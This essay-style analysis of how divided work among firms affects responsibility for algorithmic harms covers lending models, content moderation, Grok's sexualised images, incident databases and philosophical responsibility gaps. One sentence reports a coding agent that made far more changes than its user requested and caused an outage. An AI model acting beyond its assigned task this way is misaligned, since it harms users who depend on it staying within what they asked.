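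In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) penalised Apple and Goldman for other failings, one of which came from how they divided the work. To dispute a charge, a customer filled in a short form on her iPhone and sent a message, which Apple had to pass on to Goldman. In June 2020 Apple added a second form. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) with Apple, tens of thousands of customers didn't complete it, and Apple never sent their disputes to Goldman. For at least a year, neither firm contacted these customers again or investigated their complaints. Some waited a long time for refunds, and Goldman reported some to credit bureaus over uninvestigated charges.

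Goldman had agreed to investigate disputes, but these reached only Apple, which had not agreed to investigate them. A weekly comparison of the disputes customers opened with those Goldman received would have exposed the gap, but it needed figures from both firms. Two departments of one company could make the same mistake, but a single manager could order the comparison.

Goldman also mishandled disputes that did reach it, which the division of work doesn't explain. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) with Goldman attributes these failures to the bank's own technology, procedures and staff. Between August 2019 and at least December 2021, Goldman was late sending, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgments and 145,000 decision letters. Four days before the launch, a presentation to its board had described the disputes system as "not fully ready".

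The contract may have encouraged Goldman to launch anyway, because Apple could seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. Goldman was eventually ordered to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million in redress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024). Counting only these sums, a 90-day delay would have been worth its cost only if it cut the probability of those payments by at least 39 percentage points (25 divided by 64.8). There is no evidence that the board reasoned this way, and a single firm offering the card alone would also have lost business by waiting.

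Apple's adverts and checkout pages led customers to expect interest-free instalments automatically when they bought an iPhone with an Apple Card, but customers had to opt in, and in some web browsers the option did not appear. Thousands complained after paying interest they hadn't expected. The contract required Goldman to review the adverts and the checkout process for legal compliance before Apple used them. Goldman monitored both, yet customers kept seeing misleading material from December 2019 until at least July 2020. Assigning a second checker by contract is therefore not enough if the checker misses the fault or lets it pass.

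Apple paid a $25 million penalty. Goldman was responsible as the lender, but the CFPB also held Apple responsible as a "service provider" to the bank. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, and Apple said it strongly disagreed with the bureau's account.

### Upstart's shared model

Many banks and investors use a model from the vendor Upstart to approve and price personal loans. The model estimates how likely an applicant is to default or repay early, and each partner sets its own prices and approval rules. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, objected to Upstart's use of applicants' education data, which it feared would disadvantage people from historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor.

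The monitor found no evidence that any single input stood in for race, sex, national origin or age, but its method could not detect whether combinations of inputs did. Black applicants were approved at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) attributes this gap mainly to Upstart's model, because the data covered only people who would have qualified with at least one bank if the model had approved them. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge", National Mortgage News reports.

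A gap alone did not break the law. Under the disparate-impact rules of the time, the lender also had to consider whether a less discriminatory model would reasonably meet its business needs. The monitor tried many combinations of inputs and settings and focused on two alternatives. The table compares them with the model Upstart was using. The error score is Upstart's confidential measure, and lower scores are better.

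| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black applicants' approval rate as a share of white applicants' | Higher | Higher still, at 90% or more |
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Partners' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. The monitor and Upstart then argued about how to judge future alternatives.

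Upstart measures a model's error by training it on most of its past loans, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different batches held back. The average error varies from one set of batches to another. With five batches, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points and proposed accepting any alternative model whose average error was at most 10 points worse. Upstart instead looks at the differences between two models' errors on the same batches.

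An invented example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose the current model's errors on five batches are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative does exactly 5 points worse on each. The averages are 500 and 505. The standard error of the current model's average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{250}{5}} \approx 7.1,$$

where 250 is the variance of the five errors. The alternative is within 7.1 points, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart would reject it because it did worse on every batch.

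Upstart's method is better for finding out whether an alternative is less accurate, but a reliable difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor's range doesn't show whether a difference matters either. Using Upstart's 15 batches would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5 without changing what a given error costs a lender. Model 2 passes under both ranges, but only narrowly under the 5-point one.

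The monitor had other evidence that small differences may not last. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans. However, the experiment used a simplified model, and the monitor had used some of the later data to design the alternative. Model 2 was also as good as Upstart's model at predicting defaults alone. The profit estimates in the table assume that Upstart's model predicts perfectly, but the monitor's tests suggested that it overestimates defaults. Model 2 might therefore have cost lenders less than 3.6%.

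Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that lenders will rarely adopt alternative models if these must perform exactly as well as the current one, and that testing then risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart said that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably and that its own could substantially reduce the disparities. The monitor did not verify this. Neither regulators nor courts had said how much accuracy a lender must give up.

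Upstart stood to gain directly from Model 2, because it earns a fee on each accepted loan and its partners bear most of the losses from defaults. It nevertheless rejected the standard under which Model 2 would have qualified, arguing that its partners are very sensitive to accuracy. They could take their money elsewhere if loans did badly. In Tsoy's model, customers' losses affect a supplier in a similar way, through the fees customers are willing to pay. But this pressure gives a vendor a reason to prevent losses to banks, not unfair refusals, and in Upstart's case the two aims conflicted.

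The monitorship changed how Upstart tests. Upstart agreed to look for disparities before every model update, to search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 90%, and to apply most of the monitor's other criteria. Before the testing began, it had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. One vendor's changes can benefit applicants to every partner bank, none of which could retrain the model by itself. But the demand for these changes came from two advocacy groups, not from the banks responsible for the loans.

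### Earnest's untested models

The student lender Earnest built its own models and employed the people who used them, so it was developer, deployer and operator at once and had no vendor to rely on for testing. Yet the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in July 2025, alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

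Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the default rate among people from the applicant's college. The office alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleges that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to copy the refinancing decisions, which would have carried the faults in those decisions into the later model.

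Earnest had a rule that its compliance officer must receive written confirmation that any new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but the officer never received any. Perhaps each employee assumed a colleague would send it, which would be diffusion of responsibility inside a single firm. They may equally have been unaware of the rule or too busy to follow it.

The duty to explain refusals did not expose these problems, partly because the explanations were unreliable. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out factors the models used, such as the college's default rate. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons. When the software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the loan without seeing how it had reached that result. Although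 Earnest owned the whole system, this employee knew as little about it as a customer might know about a vendor's model.

Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million. It agreed to test its models every year and after events such as a model update, which avoids a weakness of New York City's audits of hiring tools, required only once a year. It must also name someone to lead the team responsible for testing. The case shows that a firm can be clearly answerable for every part of a system and still be accused of never testing it. It doesn't show how often lenders with their own models skip tests, because attorneys general investigate firms that they suspect of wrongdoing.

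### Bank rules after April 2026

Banks have had another reason to test their models, because government examiners review how they manage model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. Guidance from 2011 called for banks to have every model, including those from vendors, validated by people independent of its developers. The guidance was not law, but banks relied on it heavily.

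On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking regulators replaced their previous guidance on model risk management. They expect the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three, explained that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Examiners are therefore less likely to criticise a bank for skipping a test.

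The new guidance still covers models from outside suppliers, according to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It would therefore not cover a bank that used a language model to assess loan applications, as the invented retailer does with CVs. Under separate guidance from 2023, using an outside supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibility for obeying the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) does not list this guidance among the documents that the regulators withdrew in April.

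Regulators withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. Upstart's monitor had cited the guide to support the view that a lender may break the law by keeping an input when another would predict about as well and discriminate less.

A second change removed much of the federal pressure to look for such inputs. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised disparate impact since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which criticises the change. In April 2026 the CFPB deleted the regulation's references to disparate impact, effective 21 July. *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the bureau will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the act. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm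 Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the act.

Lenders must still give reasons for refusals, and they still may not discriminate deliberately, which includes using an input that merely stands in for race. The rule also doesn't amend the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. States can act under their own laws too. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, describes the Earnest settlement as an example of states stepping in as federal enforcement shrank. That settlement rested partly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and partly on Massachusetts consumer protection law.

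The change can reduce testing even though the lender is still the answerable party. In the earlier example, a single owner paid €30,000 for a test because it cut the expected loss by €70,000. If federal disparate-impact claims made up two thirds of that loss and then disappeared, the test would save the owner only about €23,300, and the owner would stop buying it. Splitting the loss equally among three firms had the same effect.

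### More testing than in hiring?

Lenders probably test their models for discrimination more often than employers test hiring tools, but the evidence is limited. Relman Colfax, a law firm that advises on fair lending, reports that many financial companies have done such testing for years, and that some limit how much accuracy they would give up for a fairer model, such as a 5% fall in a standard measure. It also describes an "uneven landscape" in which some lenders' programmes are weak or missing, and the firm may see more of the careful lenders. Few hiring audits have been published in New York City, but both lenders and hiring vendors can test in private, so the number of published audits doesn't show which group tests more.

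Even if lenders do test more than employers, clear responsibility may not be the main reason. Bank examiners have no close equivalent in hiring. Lenders also learn within a few years which borrowers defaulted, so they can measure a model's accuracy and profit from improving it. Employers have no equally simple measure of whether they hired the right person.

This feedback is one-sided, however, because a bank sees what it loses on bad loans but not what it would have earned from people it wrongly refused. Upstart's training data had the same gap, because it contained only loans that the company had approved and applicants had accepted. A lender could monitor defaults for years without noticing that its model was too harsh on one group.

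Public data on more kinds of loans would help. US mortgage lenders must report individual loans along with borrowers' race and sex, but no comparable system covers personal loans, credit cards or student loans. Regulators could use their confidential access to compare testing at similar lenders that build their models and those that buy them. Both kinds of lender are responsible for their decisions, so a difference in testing would be better evidence of the effect of dividing the work than any comparison with hiring. The rule change of July 2026 could also help separate the effect of responsibility from that of exposure. If lenders cut back on tests for disparate impact while remaining answerable for every loan, exposure was probably a major reason for the testing.

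## Content platforms

Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest of never testing models that it had built and run itself. Social media is a larger test of whether faults go uncorrected because work is divided among firms. Platform companies often build, deploy and run their own ranking systems, the software that determines which posts each user sees. If division between firms were the main cause, these companies should find and repair faults in those systems fairly quickly.

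### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an assault on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the operations caused more than 10,000 deaths, according to its detailed findings for the UN Human Rights Council. It also saw Facebook posts by soldiers, one of whom wrote the day after the assault began that he couldn't wait to be deployed. In March 2018 the mission's chair said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict and that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook", Time reported.

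According to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that Facebook commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, the company had about 20 million users in Myanmar but no staff or offices there. Its News Feed ranked posts and adverts for each user individually. Facebook built and ran this system itself, so it didn't need a supplier or customer to agree to a fix. However, Fortune (2018) reported that it outsourced the moderation of posts from Myanmar.

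The Intercept (2018) reported that Facebook brushed off the UN five times over calls for the murder of a human rights worker, and that the UN mission met a "slow and ineffective response" when it reported content to the company. That warning concerned particular posts, and a company can delete every post reported to it without changing the system that spreads new ones.

Facebook depended heavily on complaints to find hate speech in Myanmar. In the last quarter of 2017, it found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on there by itself. By the third quarter of 2018, that share had risen to 63% of about 64,000 items. These figures come from *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), a statement by one of Facebook's product policy managers. They leave out hate speech that neither Facebook nor its users caught, so they don't show how much got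 through. Warofka also says automatic detection was harder because most text in Myanmar used Zawgyi, which encodes Burmese letters differently from the international standard.

Facebook did not set up a dedicated Myanmar team from its product, engineering and policy staff until 2018. By November it had hired 99 native speakers to review content, about one for every 200,000 users. It also began to show violent and dehumanising content to fewer people while moderators reviewed it, a change it could make without any other firm's consent.

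BSR recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spread in Myanmar and set up a more formal internal structure of accountability for human rights. Before 2018, nobody at Facebook seems to have had the clear job of turning complaints about posts into decisions about ranking. The evidence is indirect, because BSR did not audit Facebook or judge how well it carried out its policies. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on a law blog, calls the assessment "anodyne" and suggests that Warofka's statement made the assessment sound more like an admission of fault than it was.

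In 2024 UN investigators found that the army had secretly run a network of Facebook pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya, according to The Jakarta Post (2024). They analysed posts from the second half of 2017 on 43 pages. A moderator who saw a single post could hardly have known who was behind it. Facebook was better placed to connect the pages, but only if someone there was looking for a connection.

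### Moderators in Nairobi

Facebook's parent company, Meta, runs the ranking system itself but has hired other firms to employ moderators, who decide whether a post stays up. One of these firms, Sama, ran a moderation hub in Nairobi. Its moderators were the last people to check what the software let through, and two lawsuits concern whether Meta is legally responsible for how they were treated.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, says that working conditions were poor, his pay was irregular and he lost his job for trying to form a union. A second group of about 185 moderators sued in March 2023. They say that Sama dismissed them and that Majorel, the contractor that replaced it, refused to consider hiring them, as The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* reports. They want $1.6 billion in compensation, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal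 in Kenyan court*.

Meta argued that nobody could sue it in Kenya because it had no activities there and did not employ the moderators directly. Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, describes companies that argue this way as "both fully present and strategically absent". Kenya's labour court rejected Meta's argument in both cases in 2023. Settlement talks with the larger group collapsed that year, and the Court of Appeal upheld the rulings in September 2024.

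The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026, but in the most recent step reported, Justice Nduma Nderi postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks such lawsuits, says the postponement delayed progress towards a trial. The courts have therefore yet to decide whether the moderators' allegations are true, although they have settled where the moderators can sue.

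These employment cases contain no count of harmful posts that moderators missed, but they show how a company can keep control of a system while disputing its responsibility for the people who check it. Outsourcing could weaken that check. A moderator can remove a post but can't change the ranking that spread it, and her observations may have to pass through a contractor that wants to keep its client. If the client changes contractors and the whole workforce leaves, the new moderators must learn the same patterns again. Nobody has publicly compared the error rates of outsourced moderators with those of moderators Meta employs directly, so the size of any effect is unknown.

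### Grok's images

xAI develops the chatbot Grok, and the social network X offers it to its users. Both companies belong to Elon Musk's business group. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and get back a sexualised version, even if the person was a child. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

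X held its users responsible, announcing at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users who asked for sexual deepfakes were certainly to blame, but X and xAI, unlike those users, could stop Grok from making more for other people. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, and by 15 January X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. X also limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still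 on the Grok platform.

The law treated X and xAI differently, although they had the same owner. UK law covers images that users share with one another, so Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. But the law generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot creates for one user without searching the internet. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it therefore couldn't investigate xAI's separate Grok service for creating illegal images. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, opened its own investigation into both companies, covering Grok's development as well as its deployment.

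X's own checks had a similar gap, even though X and Grok had the same owner. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although Grok was built into the platform, and one report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that X should have included Grok in its assessments.

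The European Commission opened a case on 26 January and is examining, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's risks before deploying it, PPC Land reports. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia temporarily banned Grok, according to The Express Tribune (2026). In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

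Ofcom's case was also open at its last update in October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. During the investigation, Ofcom discovered that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography that X meant to restrict to adults, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it, according to the regulator's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026).

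### Diffusion or profit

Diffusion of responsibility can occur inside a company, where the ranking team may assume that the policy team is watching for harm. A company may also leave a fault alone because repairing it would cost more than the company stands to lose. Outsiders may not be able to tell which of these explains why a fault was not repaired.

In the earlier example, a single owner that faced claims for only a quarter of the harm had no financial reason to pay for the €30,000 test. Putting one well-informed manager in charge wouldn't change this. But an owner that bears the whole loss acts against its own financial interest if it skips the test. Diffusion of responsibility could explain that mistake, and a named manager might correct it.

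Internal documents could help distinguish financial causes from diffusion of responsibility. A refused request for more moderators would suggest that money was the cause, whereas diffusion is more likely if each team knew about a risk but thought another team was responsible for it.

For Grok, the evidence points more towards commercial motives. Vergnolle argues that its owners removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, "edginess" and market value. She cites a report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, though no court has confirmed this. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The team could have been that small because xAI wanted to save money or because managers each thought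 safety was somebody else's job. But xAI also advertised a "spicy" mode for making videos, which is hard to attribute to inattention.

The fault in X's age checks looks more like an oversight, because X repaired it as soon as Ofcom pointed it out. However, a company might also act this way if it knew about a fault and waited until a regulator noticed.

Meta's handling of scam adverts shows that a single firm can repeatedly identify a risk without dealing with it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from millions of such adverts, which people in the EU had seen billions of times. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports. Meta can't have been unaware of the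 general problem. Removing scam adverts can reduce its advertising revenue, but the Commission did not give that as the reason the risk persisted. Perhaps the people who wrote the reports expected the advertising team to act on them. Meta can still contest the findings. If they stand, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The Myanmar evidence fits both explanations, unclear responsibility and too little spending. The lack of a local team suggests that nobody in particular was responsible for moderation there. But reviewers cost money, and Facebook hired most of them only after the criticism became public. It banned several military leaders when the UN mission published its report (Jamieson and Whittaker, 2018, *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'*). In 2018 Facebook both gave a team responsibility for Myanmar and spent more on moderation there,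 so the improvement in detection doesn't show which had been lacking.

All these failures occurred in systems controlled by a single company or owner, so a serious fault can last even when control isn't divided between firms. This doesn't show that dividing control is harmless. These cases became known because they went badly, and a fair comparison would need to include companies whose systems worked.

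### What incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections of AI failures, gathers news reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Volunteers and editors submit the reports, and each entry lists an alleged developer and an alleged deployer, either of which can be an individual. If the two differ, the website marks them as related entities.

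Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025.

| Who the database listed | Share of incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Developer and deployer known, and the same | Almost 45% |
| Developer and deployer known, and different | About 27% |
| Only one of them known | About 19% |
| Neither known | 9.4% |

Richards and colleagues report that both parties were known in 71.5% of incidents and neither was known in 9.4%, and the second and third figures follow from these. Where both were known, they were different parties in about 37% of incidents. The overall mix may have changed since then. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses the same database, lists the developer as unknown in almost half of incidents, though it may also classify unknown developers differently.

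The developer and deployer fields give only a rough picture of who was involved. Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crashes among the incidents in which one large technology company was both developer and deployer, but each car also had a driver, who was the operator. The developer field can also cover several suppliers, because it includes anyone who produced part of the system. In a May 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 made far more changes than its user had requested and caused a 33-minute outage. The agent was following third-party rules, and the report doesn't establish whether the model, the rules or the combination was at fault.

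The database is more useful for studying how companies respond. When a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made many more errors than advertised, its developer said customers could tailor it to their own practice. When *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said a supplier had given assurances that humans wrote them. Both companies pointed to another party, but their responses don't show that either had relied on that party before the failure.

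Incidents were no more likely to have a recorded response when one clearly identifiable company had both developed and deployed the system. Such incidents made up almost 45% of the database but only 33% of the 48 incidents for which editors had recorded a response. This is weak evidence about how companies respond, because most of the recorded responses came from victims, legislators and others, or were remarks to journalists. Only five of the 163 responses were official statements of the kind the editors had wanted.

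It would be tempting to conclude from the table that chains are safer, since incidents with one firm in both roles outnumber those with two. But the number of incidents in the database depends on three things. If $N$ systems of some kind are in use, a share $r$ of them cause harm, and a share $d$ of those harms reach the database, it will contain about

$$N \times r \times d$$

incidents. Only $r$ shows how often the systems fail, and the database provides neither $N$ nor $d$.

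Richards and colleagues' percentages imply that one firm filled both roles in about 430 incidents and different firms filled them in about 255. The next table uses three invented totals for the number of systems to show what failure rates these counts would imply if every harm reached the database and no system failed twice.

| Systems run by their developer | Systems run by another firm | Failures per 1,000, same firm | Failures per 1,000, different firms |
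| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 14 | 9 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 43 | 5 |

The same incidents could therefore mean that chains fail almost three times as often as single firms, or about a ninth as often. Counting the systems would not be enough either, because a ranking system that serves a billion people has more chances to harm someone than a CV screener at one retailer. A better comparison would count failures per million decisions among systems of the same type.

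The share of harms that reach the database also varies. Journalists prefer surprising stories about well-known companies, and nearly all the reports are in English. A few editors submitted many of the entries, so their interests affect the totals. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system for locating gunfire, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit. According to the AI Incident Database, the founders hoped that companies and governments would share their own records, but after eight years this hasn't happened as planned.

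Reporting may be least complete where checking is worst. An applicant who never learns that a program rejected her because of her age can't report it to a journalist. Developers, deployers and operators who all miss such faults could therefore have fewer entries in the database than a company that finds and admits its own mistakes.

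## Whether sharing a decision reduces anyone's moral responsibility

A manager who relies on a vendor to test her hiring tool may feel less responsible for its faults and may expect less of the blame. Neither fact settles whether she *is* less responsible, which is a moral question. Someone who thinks that sharing a decision does reduce responsibility, perhaps to nothing, could argue as follows:

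1. Many people contributed to the harm.
2. None of them was necessary to it, knew about it or had control over it.
3. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if at least one of those three things is true of her.
4. So nobody is morally responsible for the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise.

### Testing the premises

The premise about many contributors is true of the age fault in the invented hiring example, because the model, the software company's instructions and the retailer's cut-off of 70 all contributed to it.

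Whether any contribution was necessary depends on the applicant. Suppose an unbiased tool would have given Ruth, the rejected 58-year-old, 73 points. The model takes off three points and the instructions another three, leaving her with 67. If either company had removed its penalty, she would have scored 70 and passed. She would also have passed if the cut-off had been 67. Each of the three firms' contributions was therefore necessary to her rejection.

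Suppose another older applicant, Joan, deserves 71 points and gets 65. Removing only one of the penalties would have raised her score to 68, which is still too low. Each company can truthfully say that removing its own penalty would not have helped her.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, objected to blaming officials purely by rank and to blaming the whole organisation (Thompson, 1980). He proposed asking whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains what is wrong with the excuse that someone else would have done the same. Everyone involved can use it, which would imply that nobody caused the outcome. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing there were no other sufficient cause.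 By this test, both companies helped cause Joan's rejection.

Perhaps nobody knew about the age fault, but Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Workday has faced a lawsuit over age bias since 2023, so a retailer buying a screening tool today can hardly say that it never thought of the risk. The retailer could also have compared the ages of rejected and accepted applicants in an afternoon. The model company has a better excuse, because it never sees the retailer's applicants.

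Nobody controlled the whole chain, but people can be responsible for how they use the control they have. Thompson points out that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. The retailer could have lowered the cut-off or dropped the tool, and the software company could have rewritten its instructions. The recruiter has the strongest excuse if she could not open the rejected files and nobody had asked her to look for patterns.

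The second premise is therefore false of the retailer and the software company, though it may be true of the recruiter. The premise looks more plausible when people describe the harm vaguely. It is much harder to say who is responsible for older people's poor job prospects than to say who is responsible for the retailer going a year without comparing the ages of the people it rejected with the ages of those it interviewed.

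Thompson concedes that this method has a limit. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, the blame all the individuals deserve may still add up to less than seems proportionate to the damage. This would be a responsibility gap in Da Silva's sense.

### Machines that learn

The best-known argument for a responsibility gap concerns machines, and it would apply even if one person owned and ran the machine. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary products. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The user knows from the instructions, written or implied, what the product will do, and so has control over it.

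A machine that learns in use can change the rules it follows. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building told it to ignore her. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept these gaps in responsibility.

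Matthias's argument is weaker for the CV-screening tool. The language model in the example doesn't learn from the retailer's applicants, and its behaviour changes only when the model company releases a new version. Nobody may be able to predict a particular CV's score, but the software company could change only the dates on 500 CVs and discover that older applicants lose three points on average. A developer can be responsible for failing to look for a pattern even if every individual case is unpredictable. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

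Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps, some accept the gaps but aren't troubled by them, and others are worried by them.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. It can include demands that someone put things right in future, as well as blame for the past. Johannes Himmelreich (2019), writing about autonomous weapons, rejects the assumption that a commander lacks control over a weapon that picks its own targets. He holds that being in command can be enough to make a person responsible. The retailer's head of recruitment is in a similar position, since she decides whether the tool runs.

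In 2022, Peter Königs asked people who believe in responsibility gaps to say more precisely when one occurs and why anyone should worry if it does. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected fewer people than human recruiters do might be an improvement even if nobody deserved blame for the remaining mistakes. But this is less reassuring if firms check their tools mainly because they fear blame.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. His *AI and Responsibility* (2024) begins with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss it as bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. Kiener calls this being answerable, and it doesn't require fault.

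Kiener then applies the idea to a self-driving car. Carol designed software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but he holds that Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer.

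If he is right, the third premise of the argument is false, because a person can be responsible without having known about the harm or been able to prevent it. But he defends a fairly mild kind of responsibility. A driver who was not at fault may fulfill it by explaining that he did his best and failed. Someone who thinks a harm calls for blame will still see a responsibility gap.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a newer argument for responsibility gaps. They point out that nobody can imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse, and argue that some arrangements make it impossible to hold anyone to account. But they also say that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible again. The managers who chose the original arrangement may therefore be responsible for that choice, especially if they knew that nobody would have to answer for the results.

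### Why responsibility does not come in shares

A person might accept that she is responsible and still think that sharing the decision makes her less so. If three firms could each have stopped the age fault, perhaps each is a third responsible. Derek Parfit criticised this way of counting in his discussion of mistakes in "moral mathematics" (*Reasons and Persons*, 1984, chapter 3).

In one of Derek Parfit's cases, rising water has trapped a hundred miners. Four people can save them by standing on a platform whose weight raises a lift. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If she credits herself with an equal share of the lives saved, she will join the platform, because a quarter of a hundred is 25, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without her, so by joining she saves nobody who would otherwise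 have died, and the ten people elsewhere drown when she could have saved them.

Counting only the difference each act makes can also go wrong. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference to whether he died. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms no one. The two penalties on Joan's score are such a set if someone at each company should have known better.

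Suppose the hiring tool unfairly rejects 300 older applicants, and any one of the three firms could have prevented this alone. If the retailer had acted, all 300 people would have had a fair chance, and the other two firms' failures don't make its own any smaller. Dividing the rejections equally among the firms would therefore understate the retailer's responsibility by assigning it only 100.

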